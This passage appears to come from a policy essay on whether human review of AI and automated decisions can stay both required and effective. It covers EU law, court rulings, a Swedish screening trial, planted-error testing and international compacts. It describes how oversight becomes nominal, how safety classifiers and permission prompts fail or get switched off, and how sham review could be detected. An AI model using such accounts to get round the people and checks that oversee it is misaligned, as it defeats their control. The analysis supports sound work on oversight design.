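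Permission prompts disappeared as quickly as the account of entrenchment would predict, because hardly anything else depended on them. A user could switch them off without rewriting a contract or asking a colleague. Pull request approval is harder to remove because other engineers, release procedures and auditors rely on it. At Anthropic, a person still had to approve pull requests even after AI had taken over most of the reviewing. Human approval may also have lasted because finished code gives a person more to judge than a single command does.

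Competition helps to explain the difference between Anthropic and arXiv. A company whose coding agent asked for permission every minute would risk losing customers to one whose agent did not. arXiv has few serious rivals, so it can make authors wait. It also has a reason to protect its volunteers' time, because they can leave if the work becomes unbearable and are hard to replace. A software company does not have that reason when its customers, rather than its employees, do the approving.

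## Can rules and design keep a human decision both in place and effective?

A lender that slowed down to protect its reviewers' time, as arXiv did, might lose customers to faster rivals, so a law that binds all lenders is more likely to keep people involved. The European Union has two such laws, which work differently.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems. These include software that calculates credit scores, though not software that detects financial fraud, as the trade body Leaseurope notes. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to build these systems so that the people in charge can:

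- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- interpret its output correctly
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

The European Commission's *Article 26*, a companion rule, requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

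Most of Article 14 concerns what a person is able to do. It would allow software to decide every loan as long as a trained employee could monitor it and step in. The article rarely requires a person to make the decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person wrongly confirms half of all false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only a quarter. But two people who look at the same blurred photograph after the same software has suggested a name will tend to make the same mistakes. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from the second check.

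These requirements were due to apply from August 2026. An amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems in use before those dates have to comply only if their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private lender that starts using a scoring system in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 14 until it significantly changes the design, which gives it a reason not to improve the software.

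### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, explain their side and contest the decision.

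One way to get around the word "solely" is to divide the process between two companies, so that one calculates a score and the other formally decides. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A German woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, failed to get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it was calculated, but withheld the details as a trade secret and said that its clients made the decisions. On that view, she could not get a full explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA had not decided anything and the lender did not know how the score worked.

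The Court looked at how banks used the score. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The Court therefore held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, because companies could otherwise circumvent Article 22. It also read the article as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first chance to interpret the article.

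The Court's reasoning is close to the rough test of influence, because it depends on how often the outcome follows the machine's output, not on whether a person takes part in the procedure. By that standard, Poland's labour offices could hardly have argued that their clerks made the decisions, since the clerks changed 0.58% of the computer's results. But the Court set no threshold, so a bank whose staff overrule one low score in ten cannot be sure whether they would count as making the decisions.

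The ruling also does not ensure that a person carefully reviews each case. If one of the exceptions applies, a person may look at the file only when the applicant objects, and few applicants do. In Michigan, appeals resolved only about 7% of the fraud findings, though judges rejected almost all the findings they reviewed. Applicants also need to know what to object to. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court ruled that applicants are entitled to an explanation they can understand of how the system used their data, and that a company cannot refuse simply by calling its method a trade secret.

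Article 22 may soon change. The European Commission has proposed moving away from its general ban, according to AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise text from the member states that appeared to drop the Commission's change (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and still have to reach a deal with the European Parliament.

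### Green's case against relying on the human check

Both laws are based on the assumption that people can do the job they are given. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies with the same assumption and found three approaches to human oversight.

| What the policy does | Green's objection |
|---|---|
| Restricts decisions made solely by a machine | An agency can comply by adding a person who changes almost nothing |
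| Lets officials override the machine | They often accept its mistakes and override it when it is right |
| Requires "meaningful" involvement, for example through training and explanations | These measures have not reliably helped people spot errors, and explanations can make them trust bad advice more |

Real discretion can also do harm. Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a recommendation against cash bail for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the screeners' disagreements with the model narrowed a racial gap. The evidence against human review is therefore more mixed than Green's conclusion might suggest, but it supports his view that a government should not assume a check works without testing it.

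Green also thinks the requirement can make matters worse. An agency can use an algorithm that is too unreliable to run alone, reassure the public that a person checks it, and blame that person when it fails. He would require the agency first to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to produce evidence that the proposed human check works. The public or its representatives would have to approve the plan before it took effect. This places the burden of proof on whoever wants the change, as European regulators did for single-pilot flying.

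An agency could collect some of the evidence with little work by checking 50 random files by hand before it launches a new rule. If the rule is wrong in one case in ten, the chance that all 50 files look fine is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. This check would very probably have exposed the problem with Robodebt's income averaging. If the rule is wrong in one case in 1,000, all 50 files will look fine about 95% of the time, so the agency would need a far larger sample or some way to find the unusual cases.

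Public approval is the less certain part of the plan. The Dutch parliament wanted a tougher line on childcare fraud, and Australia's cabinet adopted Robodebt based on a misleading proposal. Approval also goes out of date when a supplier updates the software every few weeks.

### The person who takes the blame

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human operator can protect a technological system by taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

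Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators switched off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they believed it had too much water. They had no gauge that directly measured the reactor's water level, and no indicator in the control room showed that workers had left some valves closed two days earlier. Managers had also put off dealing with filters that kept clogging. Early headlines blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor, although it also criticised the whole system. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes but objects to treating those mistakes as the whole explanation.

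Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been watching a video on her phone, so she was not powerless. But federal investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the inattention that automation predictably causes.

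A crumple zone can make a useless review profitable. By the earlier rule, a lender should drop a $5 review that catches no errors. But if the review also moves $10 of expected liability per file from the lender to an outside firm that employs the reviewers, the lender saves money by keeping it. Oversight in name only could therefore last a long time. Article 26 works against this by requiring that the reviewer have authority and support. An inspector could check this by asking how many minutes a reviewer has per case and what happened to the last one who refused to approve something.

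### What mandatory review protects

Mandatory review can be worth having even if reviewers catch few errors. It gives the person affected someone who must listen and can change the result. It also lets someone inside the organisation see the cases and refuse to continue, warn a superior or testify later. Michigan's agency switched off its automatic fraud findings after such a warning. An office with no staff on those cases could not have given it.

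Because human review is slower than software, it also limits the harm done before a flaw is found, even if the reviewers make all the same mistakes. Robodebt raised as many debts in a week as investigators had raised in a year. If a flaw took equally long to expose in both systems, it would reach 52 times as many people in the faster one.

These benefits are lost if a reviewer approves a case every two seconds, and the delay caused by review harms everyone whose case is in order. In the Dutch childcare affair, staff and judges took part throughout, yet parents still waited years for a remedy. To secure these benefits, a law would have to guarantee the reviewer's time and power as well as the reviewer's presence.

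In a May 2025 list of research projects, Raymond Douglas, who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit and colleagues, says he expects such red tape against gradual disempowerment to be "basically doomed in the long term, and pretty crucial in the short term". He adds that the approach depends on finding barriers that are useful, feasible and clear enough to enforce.

He does not explain the first half of that judgment, but AI's speed gives one reason to agree with it. In the earlier example, a case took eight hours of work and one hour of review. As AI shortens the eight hours, the benefit of breaking a rule that requires the review grows.

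| Work becomes faster by a factor of | Hours per case with review | Hours without | Speed advantage of skipping the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 1.13 times |
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.25 times |
| 100 | 1.08 | 0.08 | 13.5 times |
| 1,000 | 1.008 | 0.008 | 126 times |

Even if a regulator can deter lenders from gaining 13%, it may not be able to deter them from becoming 126 times as fast. But the calculation assumes that nobody redesigns the review, and a better design can keep much of the review's value while taking far less time.

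### Fewer decisions, with more at stake

People can decide on plans and rules instead of single cases. Users of coding agents reject far more plans than single actions, and stock exchanges let people set in advance how far prices must fall before trading halts. A bad rule affects every case it covers, as with the Dutch student grants, so people who write rules also need to see a sample of the results.

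Alternatively, people can keep deciding individual cases, but only those that are risky or irreversible. This saves time, and a 2005 experiment suggests it may also make reviewers more attentive. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer who sees mostly doubtful cases should therefore find more of their faults than one who sees the same cases scattered among hundreds of harmless ones.

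The weak point is whatever sorts the cases. Anthropic's classifier, for example, let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the company's test. Harm can also build up from steps that are each reversible. A bank can correct one wrong refusal, but it cannot easily undo the harm to a neighbourhood where it has refused nearly everyone for ten years. Checking a random sample of the "safe" cases would reveal both problems, though only after some harm had occurred.

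### The Swedish screening trial

Breast cancer screening provides unusually good evidence on redesigning a human decision. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial, led by the radiologist Kristina Lång, tested whether AI could identify which mammograms were worth reading twice.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two groups. For one group, two radiologists read the images without AI. For the other, software first scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas in the higher-risk images. For both groups, radiologists decided which women to call back for more tests.

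Veronica Hernström and colleagues published the detection results in 2025, and Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the two-year follow-up in 2026.

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women called back | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Called back but without cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
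| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per 1,000 women, with almost the same rate of false alarms. Finding more cancers does not always help, because some would never have caused harm. The follow-up therefore counted cancers that doctors diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening, many of which a better reading might have caught. There were slightly fewer of these under the new procedure. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that the new procedure was not meaningfully worse, and it did.

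The remaining radiologist still influenced who was called back for further tests. The software was designed to give its top score to roughly one examination in ten, while radiologists called back about one woman in fifty. A rule that called back everyone with the top score would have sent about five times as many women for further tests. It would be fairer to compare the radiologists with a rule that called back only the 2% of women the software rated as highest risk, but the trial had no such group. The trial shows that one radiologist with AI can do as well as two without it, but not how much that radiologist adds to the software.

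The trial also had advantages that most offices lack. Biopsies and two years of follow-up revealed most of the mistakes, whereas a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The radiologists were mostly experienced, and a public screening programme could test the new procedure before adopting it, much as Green proposes.

### Planting errors

An organisation that cannot wait two years to learn whether a decision was right can create cases where it already knows the answer. Airports do this by putting fake weapons in luggage scans, and their software tells the screener after each response that the weapon was not real. The test of Claude Code's users worked in much the same way.

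Planting errors measures the catch rate and also makes errors less rare. If 0.1% of loan files contain a real mistake and the lender adds mistakes to another 2%, a reviewer encounters a mistake in about one of every 48 files instead of one of every 1,000. Judging by the experiment with tools, that alone should make the reviewer miss fewer real mistakes.

Measuring an individual reviewer's catch rate is slow. If a reviewer catches 50 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%. If 2% of files contain a planted error, the reviewer must read 5,000 files to encounter 100 of them, which takes 125 working days at 40 files a day. A team of 25 would read that many in a week, so a lender can quickly learn whether its review works, but it needs longer to learn which reviewers are good at it.

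Planted errors also test only for faults that somebody has thought of, and they can do damage if they get into real decisions. Reviewers should know that tests will happen, even if they do not know when. In 2021 the maintainers of Linux, the open-source operating system, banned contributions from the University of Minnesota because its researchers had, without asking permission, submitted deliberately flawed code to study the review process.

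### Practice without the system

Reviewers can pass such tests only if they know the work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, argues that the law can guarantee a chance to intervene but can't guarantee that the reviewer will know when to do so. It calls for institutions to have a duty to ensure regular practice without AI, and for rules that require reviewers to show they can override the system.

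A study of colonoscopy gives the proposal some support. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% before the change to 22.4% after it. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between patients or heavier workloads may explain part of the fall. It also did not test whether scheduled practice would have prevented the fall.

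Practice is more efficient when the material contains plenty of mistakes. In the model from *The Institutional Window*, people whose AI failed in 1% of cases had to work through 91% of all cases to stay competent. If they practised on old cases, half of which contained an error, the same formula would put that share at 17%. A lender could also use its files with planted errors for this practice.

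Even a successful redesign can reduce the human practice it depends on. Britain's breast screening programme expects each reader to read at least 5,000 women's images a year. A service with 100,000 readings a year can keep 20 readers at that level. If a redesign cut readings by 44%, as in the Swedish trial, the service could keep only 11. It would then have fewer people to call on if the software failed, and fewer places to train their successors.

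### Could nations agree to keep people in control?

A national rule does not bind foreign competitors. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

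For some decisions, each country wants human control whatever the others do. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country would gain much from a computer that might start a nuclear war by mistake, so neither had a strong reason to cheat. An agreement is harder to sustain where speed is an advantage, as in air defence, cyberattacks or AI research.

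Suppose a country gains the equivalent of $10 billion by dropping human control in some industry, and other countries would impose sanctions worth $50 billion if they found out. The country has a financial reason to comply only if it expects the chance of detection to exceed 20%. If better AI raises the gain to $40 billion, the chance has to exceed 80%, and beyond $50 billion even certain detection would not be enough. Somebody also has to bear the expense of inspections and sanctions, and policing in insect colonies has the same weakness.

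Countries can remove some of the gain by controlling access to their markets. The AI Act also applies to foreign companies if the output of their systems is used in the EU, so a lender cannot escape Article 14 by serving European customers from abroad. Controlling market access has no effect on an army, or on a laboratory that uses its strongest models only internally.

Detecting violations is the harder problem. Satellites can count missile silos but cannot show whether an officer thought before approving a target. A country could keep a person at every screen, as the agreement required, and still let the software make every decision.

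Inspectors can detect some violations with simple arithmetic. If an agency issues 20,000 decisions a day and employs 50 reviewers for seven hours each, the reviewers have at most 63 seconds per decision. If a proper review takes ten minutes, inspectors can conclude that most cases do not get one. Reviewers with enough time may still approve everything unread, but inspectors could plant errors to check whether they do. Civilian agencies might accept such tests, but armed forces would be much less likely to, because rivals would learn from the results which mistakes get through.

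Governments may also not want to catch one another violating a compact on human control. Douglas cautions that competition is only part of the problem, and that governments may have their own reasons to reduce people's influence. Two governments that both want fewer officials able to refuse an order could sign such a compact and overlook each other's violations. Published figures on reviewers' caseloads and on how many planted errors they catch would let courts, journalists and citizens check compliance too.
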